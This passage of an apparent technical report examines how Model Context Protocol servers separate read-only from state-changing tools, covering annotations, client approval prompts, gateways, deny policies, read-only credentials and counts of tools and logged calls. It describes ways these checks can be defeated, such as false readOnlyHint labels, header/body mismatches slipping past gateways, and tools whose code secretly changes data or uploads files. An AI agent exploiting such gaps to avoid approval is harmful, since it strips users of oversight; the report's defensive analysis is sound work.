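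Each request in the program still has its own HTTP method, so the distinction between reading and changing data remains behind the tool. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and tells them to check permissions and obtain any approval in the software that receives the program's requests, before a change takes effect. Users also choose the agent's permissions when they connect, which limits what `execute` can do. Both checks depend on the server, however, and a client that sees only the call to `execute` can't easily tell a lookup from a deletion.

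Cloudflare's server also has a setting that restores one tool per operation, with names such as get_workers_scripts and post_d1_database. The separation between read-only and state-changing operations is visible again in this mode, but the longer tool list takes up far more of the model's input.

### What bundling saves

Tool descriptions take up part of the model's input, which is limited to a certain number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server* reproduces Cloudflare's comparison, which uses a model with room for 200,000 tokens.

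| How the server presents the operations | Tools | Tokens | Share of the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool each, with full descriptions | 2,594 | 1,170,523 | 585% |
| One tool each, with required arguments only | 2,594 | 244,047 | 122% |
| Tools that run code | 3 | about 1,100 | 0.5% |

With one tool per operation, even the shortened list would not fit in the model's input. But Cloudflare measured only the length of the descriptions, not whether agents choose the right operation more often or finish more tasks when they write code instead of picking from a list. Cloudflare's interface is also unusually large. Its full descriptions average about 450 tokens per tool, so 20 of them would take up 4.5% of the same model's input.

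GitHub said it merged tools to reduce clutter, help the model reason more clearly and improve speed, but it published no measurements with these claims. It also lets users load only the groups of tools they need, saying that a shorter list helps the model choose. Stripe says its two general tools give models access to much of its API without filling their input.

These savings are a reason to have fewer tools, but providers can reduce the number without combining reads and state changes in one tool. GitHub went from 19 tools to five while keeping the two separate. Combining them, with one tool for issues and one for pull requests, would have left two tools, so GitHub still made 14 of the 17 possible reductions.

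If Cloudflare split its execute tool into one that could send only GET requests and another that could send anything, the extra description would take perhaps 500 tokens. The token saving compared with full descriptions would fall from 99.91% to 99.87%. The split would have a larger effect on how agents work. A program that reads the current rules and then changes them would have to be gated for the whole run, so an agent could run its lookups ungated only by splitting the job into two calls. Some lookups would still be gated, because Cloudflare's analytics service receives its queries by POST.

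Keeping the tools separate but loading fewer of them also saves space. Carey describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, searches for tools that seem relevant to the task and shows the model only those. Someone has to maintain the search, and each tool it finds still uses tokens, but every operation keeps its own name.

### Read, write and commit

Some designers want more than two classes of tool. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a system for managing work orders across store chains, in which every tool declares one of three modes.

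| Mode | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Read | No side effects, so the agent can call it speculatively | 45 |
| Write | Changes state within the caller's own area | 24 |
| Commit | Has effects that are irreversible or reach beyond that area, such as publishing to every store | 16 |

Before carrying out a commit, an agent must preview it by asking the tool for a summary of what would change. The call may also need a person's approval. The commit category is broader than Kovalenko and Redchych's category of destructive calls, since an edit that reaches another brand's stores can be a commit even if it is reversible.

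The system also works out a risk level for each call from its arguments, so creating 50 tickets in a batch counts as riskier than creating one. Calls at the two highest levels wait for approval. Over four weeks of use, Pan and Hou counted 23 state-changing calls, out of 1,247, for which the system raised the risk level unnecessarily. To prevent duplicates, every write or commit carries an identifier, and a repeated call within 24 hours returns the stored result of the first.

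Pan and Hou compared their interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks, using MiniMax-M2.7 for both. Agents completed 44 tasks with the new interface and 32 with the old one. People had to step in on 3 tasks with the new interface and 11 with the old one. These results are weak evidence that the three modes help, because the interfaces differed in many other ways. The new one accepted descriptions such as "downtown branch" where the old one required an exact identifier, and it suggested next steps after each call. Errors from invented identifiers fell from 14 to 2, which could account for much of the improvement. Pan and Hou did not test their interface without the modes, and they tested only one model, on their own system.

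Their figures for token use and task time also conflict. In the main comparison, the new interface uses 680 more tokens and takes 1.5 seconds longer per task, but in a later analysis it uses 680 fewer tokens and saves a net 1.3 seconds.

### The support agent's tools under three designs

Each of the shop's six tools already performs one operation. The shop could instead reduce them to two general tools, as Stripe did, or merge the operations on orders using GitHub's approach.

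| Design | Read-only tools | State-changing tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | search_orders, get_order, get_refund_policy | change_address, cancel_order, issue_refund | 6 |
| One for reading, one for writing | shop_read | shop_write | 2 |
| Merged on each side | order_read (search, get), get_refund_policy | order_write (change_address, cancel), issue_refund | 4 |

All three designs keep the line, so the 14-call support case would still need only two approvals under any of them.

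The designs differ once the shop wants to treat one change differently from another. Suppose it decides that a wrong address is easy enough to correct and that only cancellations and refunds need approval. With six tools, it removes change_address from the list of gated tools. With order_write, the gate has to read the "method" argument to tell an address change from a cancellation. With shop_write, the gate has to identify a refund from the contents of the request, as Stripe's server does. If the gate checks only tool names, a shop using either merged design must keep requiring approval for address changes or stop requiring it for cancellations too.

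The shop would gain little in return. At Cloudflare's average of 450 tokens per tool, its six descriptions take up about 2,700 tokens, or 1.4% of a 200,000-token input. With 60 operations, the share would be nearly 14%, and merging would become worthwhile. Even then, the shop could merge only the lookups and keep a separately named tool for each change, so that an employee approving a call sees "issue_refund" rather than "shop_write".

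## How a read-only label becomes a permission

When a shop gives its agent separate tools for lookups and changes, the software around the model needs a more definite way to tell them apart than guessing from a name like get_order. MCP therefore lets a server label its tools with annotations. A label has no effect until other software acts on it, usually by letting a read-only tool run without anyone's approval. The protection then depends on whether the label is true and on who could bypass that software.

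### The four annotations

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added annotations. Four of the annotations are true-or-false values that describe a tool's behaviour. If a server omits one, the client has to assume a default. The protocol's schema, the formal description of its messages, defines these annotations.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default if missing | Applies to |
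|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | All tools |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates, and not just add things | true | Tools that are not read-only |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Tools that are not read-only |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | All tools |

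The destructiveHint and idempotentHint annotations add no information about a read-only tool, because it cannot be destructive and repeating a lookup changes nothing. The openWorldHint annotation still matters for lookups, because a web search reads external content, which can contain a prompt injection.

The shop could annotate two of its tools as follows. The last column shows what a client should assume about a tool with no annotations.

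| Annotation | get_order | issue_refund | Unlabelled tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | true | false | false |
| destructiveHint | Not applicable | true | true |
| idempotentHint | Not applicable | false | false |
| openWorldHint | false | true | true |

The get_order tool reads the shop's own database, so its openWorldHint is false. The issue_refund tool sends money through an outside payment company, and calling it twice may pay the customer twice. True is the better choice for its destructiveHint, because clients use this annotation to decide when to warn the user, and a refund is hard to take back. A shop could set it to false by reading the definition literally, since MCP contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and a refund arguably just adds a payment to the books without deleting or overwriting anything.

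A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool the same way as issue_refund. It will still be careful with issue_refund if the shop forgets to annotate it, but it will also treat get_order like a refund if that label is missing. In the 14-call support case, a server without annotations would leave the employee approving all 14 calls again, which wastes the employee's time but does not let an unwanted refund through. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge, however, that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

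The meaning of "read-only" varies a little. In the schema, a read-only tool does not modify "its environment". Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, is stricter. Under its definition, a read-only tool has no side effects beyond using computing resources and creates no data in any system. Taken literally, this would exclude a get_order tool that writes a line to a log, so the developer again has to decide what counts as state.

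Providers disagree even more about openWorldHint. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* lists it as true for every tool on the sales software company's server, because they all reach the company's own backend. By that reasoning, get_order would be open-world too. StackOne, which sells ready-made connections between agents and business software, also sets it to true for every tool, because its tools call other companies' interfaces. MCP's maintainers accept that "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine. But if every tool on a server has the same value, a client can't use it to pick out the web searches.

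StackOne derives its other labels from the effects a developer declares for each action. A tool is read-only if all its effects are "read" or "search", and destructive if any of them is "delete". StackOne never infers idempotentHint, because the HTTP method is a poor guide when one action involves several steps. Deriving the labels keeps them consistent across a large catalogue, but a refund would count as destructive only if the developer declared a "delete" effect or overrode the label by hand.

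### The dispute over untrusted labels

Someone who writes a server to delete users' files has good reason to set readOnlyHint to true. The client usually sees the label but not the code behind it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they would do with it if they couldn't. Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

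As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint and required clients to distrust hints by default. A client that knows something about a server can choose how far to rely on that server's hints. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

According to the maintainers' post of March 2026, most clients treat a server as trusted once a user installs it and make no further distinction. A user who installs a server therefore accepts its labels for every tool it offers. This can include tools the provider adds later, because MCP allows a server's list of tools to change.

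A client can safely accept a "destructive" label from an unknown server, because the worst result is an unnecessary warning. The dangerous labels are those that remove a check, chiefly `readOnlyHint: true`. The maintainers similarly say that a client can't use this label to skip a confirmation unless it trusts the server.

The same post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. The maintainers argue that if an annotation is valuable only when it is true, its author is really asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. This test makes readOnlyHint an awkward case, because annotations are most often used to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, and skipping the prompt is safe only if the label is true. The maintainers accept this use for trusted servers but advise developers to keep their safety guarantees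 in deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions. This only partly answers Spahr-Summers, because the label can save users some approvals on a server they already have reason to trust but doesn't help them decide whether to trust it.

Later revisions have not changed the four annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the large revision of July 2026, lists no change to them. An interest group on annotations is now reviewing whether the existing four are adequate, and its page on the Model Context Protocol site lists six open proposals, some of which would label how trustworthy or sensitive data is. The group is also considering annotations that the software determines while the agent is running. These could help with a tool like GitHub's label_write, whose fixed annotation has to cover both creating and deleting labels.

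### What clients do with the labels

When someone proposes an annotation, the maintainers now ask what a client would do differently because of it. For the existing four, they suggest that a client could skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn the user before a destructive call, retry a failed idempotent call, and check an open-world tool's results for untrusted content.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, uses annotations to set tool permissions. According to Anthropic's checklist for server developers, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt the user. If the shop connected its server to Claude with the annotations above, get_order could run unattended, but issue_refund would need the user's confirmation every time.

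Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar setting called "writes" mode. According to *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), when the agent calls an MCP tool, this mode first checks destructiveHint and asks the user for approval if the value is true. Otherwise, it runs the tool immediately if readOnlyHint is true and asks for approval if it is not. A shop that labelled issue_refund as additive would still get a prompt because the tool is not labelled read-only.

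Because of the order of these checks, Codex asks for approval when a server labels a tool as both read-only and destructive. This protects mainly against careless labelling, since a dishonest server operator would leave out the destructive label, though Vaughan presents it as a way to stop a tool from bypassing the gate.

VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* explains that an agent in the code editor can request any enabled tool, but permission checks still determine whether the call runs. VS Code also has a separate two-step approval for tools that open a web address, so it does not treat every external read as harmless. According to VS Code's *Use tools in chat*, the user can allow a tool once, for the current session, for the workspace or for all future calls. The broader choices save clicks on a tool like get_order, which may lack a read-only label because of an oversight on the server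 side. For issue_refund, the broadest choice would approve later refunds whose amounts the user has not seen.

Clients make little other use of the labels. As of March 2026, MCP's maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or that showed annotations in its approval prompts. An employee approving issue_refund would therefore see the request but no warning that a repeated call might refund the customer twice.

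MCP allows a client to skip prompts for lookups. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and that clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Each client decides which operations are sensitive.

### What Anthropic's directory requires

Because Claude acts on the labels, Anthropic checks them when a developer submits a server to its directory of connectors. Every tool needs a title and either readOnlyHint or destructiveHint, whichever applies. According to Anthropic's answers to developers' questions, missing annotations are the most common problem and cause 30% of rejections.

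The directory also requires separate tools for reading and writing. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both safe HTTP methods, such as GET, and unsafe ones, such as POST or DELETE, even if the tool's description explains the difference. The developer must split it into a read-only tool and at least one that writes, ideally with separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. Stripe's two general tools would meet the minimum. It is less clear whether Cloudflare's execute tool would. A single program can send both kinds of request, but Anthropic's example of a forbidden tool is one with a method parameter, not one that runs code.

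These rules make labels more common, but they can't ensure that every label is true. The Anthropic directory policy requires tool descriptions to match what the tools do, but by default an automatic scan decides whether a server can enter the directory as a "Community" connector. Human reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the server for "Verified" status, and Anthropic warns that even "Verification isn't a security audit." A scan can easily detect a missing label, but to detect a false one, somebody has to run the tool and look for changes, or read its code.

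Without written permission, Anthropic does not accept software into the directory that transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users, however well its developer labels it. This would probably rule out issue_refund. For servers that need more power than a public listing should have, Anthropic suggests that the developer list a version with safe defaults and give business customers a separate address with elevated permissions. The shop could list its three lookups this way and give its own staff the address of a server with all six tools. Users of the second server would have to trust the shop's labels, which is reasonable when the shop is also the user.

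### Where to enforce the line

Checks at several points between the model and the data can use a label. The table ranks these checks from easiest to hardest to defeat, based on what someone would need to control.

| Place | What the check relies on | Who could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the client | The server's label and the user's attention | A server with a false label, or a user who approves without reading |
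| Permission mode in the agent's runtime | A read-only flag on each tool | A tool author who sets a false flag, or anyone who controls the program running the agent |
| Gateway between client and server | The tool's name and sometimes its arguments | Anyone who can reach the server by another route |
| Provider's access rules | The provider's record of what each tool does | A provider that mislabels a tool, or an administrator who can edit the rules |
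| Credential | The permissions attached to it | Whoever issues credentials, or anyone who leaves a more powerful one within the agent's reach |

The ranking applies when each check works as designed, but a carefully maintained gateway may protect a shop better than a credential with more permissions than it needs.

### Agentao's four modes

A runtime, the program that runs the agent and carries out its calls, can apply a fixed policy without asking the user each time. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime with four permission modes for agents on a user's own machine.

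| Mode | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| read-only | Allows reading and searching, and refuses every tool without a read-only flag |
| workspace-write | Allows controlled edits to project files, asks before broad shell or network actions, and refuses destructive commands |
| full-access | Allows ordinary tools but keeps its checks on high-risk actions |
| plan | Allows planning and safe inspection, and refuses changes to files, memory or tasks |

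When the model proposes a call, Agentao goes through its checks in this order:

1. It refuses the call if the call breaks a fixed safety rule.
2. In read-only mode, it refuses the call if the tool has no read-only flag.
3. It refuses the call if it matches a ban set for the current run.
4. It looks for a matching rule from the user or the host, the application that contains Agentao. The first match decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask.
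5. If there is none, it applies the first matching rule of the current mode.
6. If still no rule matches, it asks when the tool requires confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

Suppose the shop has a host rule that allows refunds under £20. In read-only mode, the agent still cannot issue a £15 refund, because Agentao refuses it at step 2, before reaching the shop's rule. In plan mode, the restrictions apply at step 5, so in the published procedure the shop's rule at step 4 would match first and the refund would go through. A developer who wants to be certain that the agent changes nothing should choose read-only mode, even if the agent is only meant to plan.

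These checks do not depend on instructions in the model's input, and they apply to both Agentao's built-in tools and tools from MCP servers. If Agentao refuses a call, the model receives a message and can try something else. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety, and they assume that nobody has taken over the host application or the operating system. Read-only mode also depends on the flags being correct, because a tool that deletes files passes step 2 if it has a read-only flag.

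### Gateways and the July 2026 headers

An organization with many agents can avoid configuring each one by routing their traffic through a gateway, a program between the clients and the servers that forwards some calls and blocks others. Davies's filter in front of Stripe's server worked this way. A gateway can use the organization's own list of permitted tools, so it doesn't have to rely on the server's labels. However, someone has to maintain the list, and a new lookup tool stays blocked until they add it.

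The July 2026 revision of MCP makes gateways simpler to build. Each HTTP request must now include Mcp-Method and Mcp-Name headers, which identify the kind of request and the tool. Previously, a gateway had to inspect the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also defines an error that a server returns when it rejects a request whose headers and body disagree. If servers didn't check for this mismatch, a client could get past the gateway by naming get_order in the header while requesting issue_refund in the body.

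Servers can also have the client copy individual arguments into headers. For example, if GitHub marked the "method" argument of its merged tool issue_write for copying, a gateway could allow "create" and block "update" without reading the rest of the request. The server's developer has to set this up, and the MCP specification warns against copying passwords or personal data, because every program along the route can read the headers.

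A gateway affects only the traffic that passes through it. A server on an employee's laptop may exchange messages directly with the client on the same machine. An agent that can run shell commands may also be able to contact a service without using MCP.

### Google Cloud's deny rule

A provider can apply the rule on its own systems, where neither the client nor the agent can switch it off. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows how an administrator can block every tool that is not read-only. The administrator writes a deny policy, which takes away permissions, and attaches it to a project, a folder or the whole organization.

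The policy has three parts. It names who it applies to, which in Google's example is everyone. It names the permission it takes away, which is the permission to call MCP tools. Finally, it sets a condition, so that it takes the permission away only for some tools:

`api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false`

The first half of this expression looks up the tool's isReadOnly attribute. The "false" inside the brackets is the fallback value if the tool has no such attribute. The second half compares the result with false. If they match, Google Cloud refuses the call.

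| Tool's isReadOnly attribute | Result of the lookup | Does it equal false? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | No | The rule does not block the call |
| false | false | Yes | Google Cloud refuses the call |
| Missing | false | Yes | Google Cloud refuses the call |

An unlabelled tool is therefore blocked, just like a tool that deletes things. If the administrator changed the fallback to true, every unlabelled tool would be allowed. A provider may add tools after the administrator has written the policy, which Google Cloud gives as one reason an agent's behaviour may change. The cautious fallback is especially useful in that case because a new tool stays blocked until somebody labels it as read-only. GitHub's read-only mode treats missing annotations the same way.

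The attribute works only in deny policies, so an administrator can't use it to grant access to read-only tools alone. The administrator has to grant permission to call tools in general, then use a deny rule to block the tools that aren't read-only.

The rule has two gaps. It relies on the label, so it would allow a tool that deletes records but has isReadOnly set to true. It also removes only the permission to call MCP tools. If the agent can also run commands with an employee's Google Cloud credentials, the rule would not stop it from deleting a database through the ordinary interface.

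### Read-only credentials

Limiting the agent's credential closes that second gap. A credential, such as a password or an access token, proves that a program may use a service, and its scopes are the permissions it grants. If the shop's agent holds a token that can only read orders, the order system will reject a cancellation whether it comes from an MCP tool, a shell command or a program the model wrote. A database can impose a similar limit through the role the agent logs in with.

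Buildkite, whose service automatically builds and tests software, offers this choice when a user connects an agent to its MCP server. The user selects "Read-only" or "Full access" on the authorization page, which shows the permissions that go with the choice. An agent with read-only access can inspect builds, logs and pipeline state, which is enough to find out why a build failed, but it does not have the tools that start builds or retry jobs. With full access, the agent can make changes, but only those the user's own Buildkite account permits.

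Here the user decides before the agent starts work, so there is no prompt to approve in a hurry later. Buildkite still has to sort its tools correctly, since a state-changing tool misclassified as read-only would be available to read-only connections. Connections made before Buildkite introduced the choice keep their existing access, so users have to reconnect those agents to reduce their permissions.

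The current MCP specification supports this design. A server can limit its tool list to those the caller's scopes permit, so it can hide issue_refund from an agent with a read-only token. The server must also enforce access controls on each call, because a client that already knows a tool's name can try to call it even if it isn't listed.

The provider has to enforce permissions for individual tools, because clients often can't. Claude authorizes a connection to a whole server, and Anthropic leaves any finer permissions to the server. Disconnecting a server in Claude removes the token from Anthropic's systems, but the token stays valid with the provider until it expires. A shop that wants to withdraw an agent's access immediately should therefore also cancel the token in its own order system.

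## What counts of published tools and logged calls show

A client can skip approval prompts for lookups only if servers label them, and the time this saves depends on how many of an agent's calls are lookups. Researchers have counted published tools and their labels, and two companies have reported how many calls to their servers read data and how many change it. The share of tools or calls that change something ranges from just under a third to about two thirds, largely because the counts measure different things.

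### Published tools and downloads

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. The servers came from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and date from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein took the tools from each project's written introduction and did not run the servers, so the count misses any tool the developer left out of it.

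A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three classes based on their names, descriptions and arguments.

| Class | What the tool does | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Retrieves data, for example from a database or a web search | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Plans, calculates or manages the agent's memory | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Affects something outside the agent, such as a file or a calendar | 36.0% | 64.8% |

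Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classified samples themselves and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The classes only roughly match the distinction between read-only and state-changing tools. Logging in to a website counts as an action, as does running code, even if the code only reads data. A tool that saves notes to the agent's memory may count as reasoning, although the notes persist. The model also had to choose a single class for each tool, so the count doesn't show which tools fit more than one.

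About 42% of the servers had no action tools. If the model classified them correctly, a user could connect an agent to one of these servers without having to gate changes. Stein found that the number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads for 3,854 of the servers from npm and PyPI, the main sites for installing JavaScript and Python packages. Over 16 months, the share of action tools in downloads rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% for servers published by registered companies. Most of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the starting share as 24%, but this hardly changes the trend.

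Download sites record installations of whole servers, not which tools an agent calls afterwards, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If someone installs a browser server and their agent only reads news pages with it, the installation still adds the server's clicking and typing tools to the action share. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that can act, but weak evidence that agents spend more of their calls acting. Stein also cautions that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Download counts exclude servers that run on the provider's own machines, since nobody has to install them.

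### How many tools have annotations

Trofimov and Novikov, who compiled the list of anomalies, also counted annotations. They used the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, as it stood on 27 July 2026. About half of its 18,688 servers had no web address because they run only on the user's machine. They requested a tool list from each of the other 9,234, without logging in or calling any tool. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Nearly all the rest failed to connect.

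Only 26.0% of the tools had no annotations, but one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher's tools, 47.2% had no annotations.

| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Labelled read-only, with destructiveHint also filled in | 52.8% | 26.0% |
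| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Many developers filled in destructiveHint on read-only tools, where it has no meaning. The most common combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% excluding the largest publisher. A filled-in annotation may come from a template, so it is poor evidence that someone thought about that particular tool.

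The 3.1% figure is also a poor estimate of how many tools can destroy something, because it leaves out unlabelled tools, which MCP's defaults treat as destructive. Including them raises the share of tools that should trigger a warning to at least 29.1%, or 50.4% excluding the largest publisher's tools.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined servers that run on the user's machine, most of which fell outside Trofimov and Novikov's census. Afsar, an independent researcher, drew 400 at random from 7,258 such servers on npm and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password.

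| Outcome | Servers |
|---|---|
| Started | 195 |
| Failed to start | 150 |
| Needed credentials | 53 |
| Package unavailable | 2 |

The servers that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. Researchers often study servers that are popular or known to work, which makes annotations look more common. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 reference and popular servers, 16 started, and only 41.5% of their tools had no annotations.

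Among the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. An earlier run by Afsar found four partly annotated servers among 214, so they seem to be rare. A client that relies on labels could skip some prompts on 37% of the 194 servers, but on the other 63% it would have to prompt for every lookup.

Because developers annotate either all of a server's tools or none, the 58.8% figure is less precise than is usual for a sample of 2,766. One server had 300 tools, 11% of the total, so a different decision by its developer would have moved the result by 11 points. The share of servers without annotations is steadier, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

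Both studies reached only about half the servers they tried. Trofimov and Novikov's 47.2% and Afsar's 58.8% are reasonable estimates for servers that work on the first attempt, but they may not hold for servers that need a password, as many business systems do.

### Tools whose code does more than they say

A tool's label can be wrong, and so can the description the model reads when it chooses a tool. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python.

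The program collects a tool's code, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep. It then prompts a language model to judge whether the code is consistent with the tool's name, description and arguments. Because the framing of a question tends to sway a model's answer, the program also asks whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, a third prompt decides. On real tools that people had checked by hand, the first question alone found 47% of the inconsistent ones, while the full procedure found 97%.

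The program flagged 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of the total and 11.2% of the 17,030 tools that had a description. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones, and found that 8 of the flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the unflagged tools were not. If both error rates held across the whole set, the program wrongly flagged about 76 tools and missed about 380. The missed tools affect the total more because there are far more unflagged tools. The true total would then be around 2,200, or 13% of the tools with a description.

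Most of these mismatches do not involve hidden changes. In 75.2% of cases the tool's function differs from its description, and the most common fault, at 35.4% of all cases, is that the tool does less than described. This may cause an agent to fail at its task, but it usually doesn't damage any data.

The remaining 24.8%, or roughly 470 tools, have undeclared side effects. These include changes to stored data or settings, but also heavy use of computing resources and sending sensitive data elsewhere. Undeclared state changes are therefore the main fault in fewer than 3% of the tools with a description. More tools may make such changes, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main fault, and several of their examples have more than one.

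| What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to an exchange once the user has approved it | Submits the order without asking |
| Runs database queries "safely" on salary records | Runs any database command and saves the changes |
| Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Returns the text of a document | Also leaves a copy of the extracted content on the disk |
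| Converts a PDF on the user's own machine | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

The salary tool is the most troubling example, because a developer who thinks of it as a query tool could easily label it read-only. A client that relied on that label would then let an agent alter or delete salaries without supervision. The order tool is less dangerous if the client has its own approval prompt, because the user would still see the request. The document tool may not matter at all, since some developers would not count a working copy as part of the state they care about.

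Servers with at least three inconsistent tools make up 8.3% of the sample but account for 60.3% of the cases of inconsistency, so a user's risk depends heavily on which servers they install. Reviewing a few tools on a new server may also indicate how reliable the rest are, because a developer who describes one tool badly often makes the same mistake on others.

### Reads and writes in logged calls

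Companies that run their own servers can count the calls agents actually make, as well as the tools agents could use. Sanity, which makes software for managing website content, logged 1.46 million calls to its MCP server from about 12,300 users between September 2025 and April 2026. Aghajani, Melvær and Requena explain in *Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them* that each call produced one log entry. Anthropic's listing for Sanity's server includes both lookups, such as query_documents and get_schema, and state-changing tools, such as patch_document_from_json and publish_documents.

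Sanity's *AI Content Operations Report* (2026) breaks the calls down as follows.

| | Reads only | Writes only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| Sessions | 44% | 8% | 48% |

A mixed call is a call to a mixed tool, and a mixed session includes both reads and writes. In 44% of sessions, requiring approval only for changes would never have interrupted the user. It would have eliminated only 49% of approvals across all calls, compared with 12 of 14 (86%) in the support case. Sanity's agents edit and publish a lot, so lookups make up a smaller share of their work.

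Sanity warns against interpreting the even split as users' choice, because its server requires a read before every write. That requirement can't be the whole explanation, since 8% of sessions contain only writes. Perhaps a read in an earlier session is enough, or some writes are exempt.

The top 1% of users also made 31.7% of all calls, and their habits vary. Sanity describes one user whose calls were evenly split between reads and writes and another, at a multilingual publisher, who made three writes for every read. At finance and insurance companies, by contrast, 80% of the activity was looking things up and auditing content. A bank that expected half its agents' calls to need approval would probably be overestimating.

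The number of write calls also does not equal the number of changes. If an agent publishes 20 posts with one call to publish_documents, the log has one write, but an employee who approves that call approves 20 publications.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, says that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP server are writes. The claim comes from a post promoting the server, and Atlassian does not explain how it sorted the calls or what period the figure covers. Writes are plausibly less common than reads, because agents often use Jira to find out what a team is working on before they update anything.

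Atlassian's server handles more than five million calls every working day. If a third of those are writes, people would have to approve over 1.6 million a day, which would take about 9,000 hours at 20 seconds each. Not requiring approval for lookups would save about twice that much time, but a company this size would probably also want to exempt the changes that are easiest to reverse.

### Why the figures differ

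| Source | What it counts | How it classifies them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Published tools | A language model reads the description | 36% action |
| Stein | Downloads, applied to every tool on a server | A language model reads the description | 65% action in the latest month |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Tools on remote servers that responded | The server's annotations | 26.0% unannotated, 3.1% declared destructive |
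| Afsar | Tools on randomly drawn local servers that started | The server's annotations | 58.8% unannotated |
| Shi and colleagues | Tools on Python servers | A language model compares description and code | 9.93% inconsistent |
| Sanity | Calls to its own server | The company's records | 50% writes |
| Atlassian | Calls to its own server | Not explained | Nearly a third writes |

These methods would give very different figures for the shop's six tools. Three of the six change something, so a count of published tools would put the state-changing share at 50%. Only two of the 14 calls in the support case change anything, so a count of calls would put it at 14%. If the shop had left out its annotations, a census like Trofimov and Novikov's would record six unannotated tools and none declared destructive, even though issue_refund pays out money.

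Counting downloads instead of listings gives popular servers more weight. Suppose one server has ten lookup tools and 100 downloads, while another has ten action tools and 900 downloads. Action tools make up half of the listed tools but 90% of the downloads. This is how action tools can be a minority of the published tools in Stein's data but account for most downloads.

An organization that wants to estimate how many approvals its staff will face needs a count of calls, preferably from its own logs. Someone designing a client needs the annotation counts, which show how often the defaults will apply. GitHub's figure of 17% for its read-only mode is a share of users, so it cannot be compared with any of these percentages.

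### How often a read-only label is false

None of these counts measures how often a tool with readOnlyHint set to true changes something. Trofimov and Novikov recorded the labels but did not call the tools, and they could not see the code on other people's servers. Afsar checked only whether annotations were present. Shi and colleagues read the code but compared it with descriptions, and a tool can have an accurate description and a false annotation. Stein and the two companies did not compare annotations with behaviour either.

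Nobody can work out the answer by combining the results either, for example by applying Shi and colleagues' rate of undeclared side effects to the tools that Trofimov and Novikov found labelled read-only, because the two studies sampled different servers. Developers who annotate their tools may also be more careful than average and so produce fewer false labels, but a template that marks every tool as read-only would produce more.

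To measure directly how many read-only labels are false, a researcher could take tools with that label and public code, run each one on a test copy of its data, and compare the state before and after. A tool might change state only when given certain arguments, so the researcher would also have to read the code for cases the test did not reach. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, at least 51,900 tools were labelled read-only. If 1% of those labels were false, about 520 state-changing tools would run without a prompt in any client that trusted their servers.

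## What controlled experiments show

Counts of tools and calls show where developers have separated reading from changing state, but not whether the separation helps. Testing that requires keeping the tasks the same and varying the separation rule. Some researchers have done this with checks that run outside the model. Others have tested whether the model itself is more careful when changing state than when reading it.

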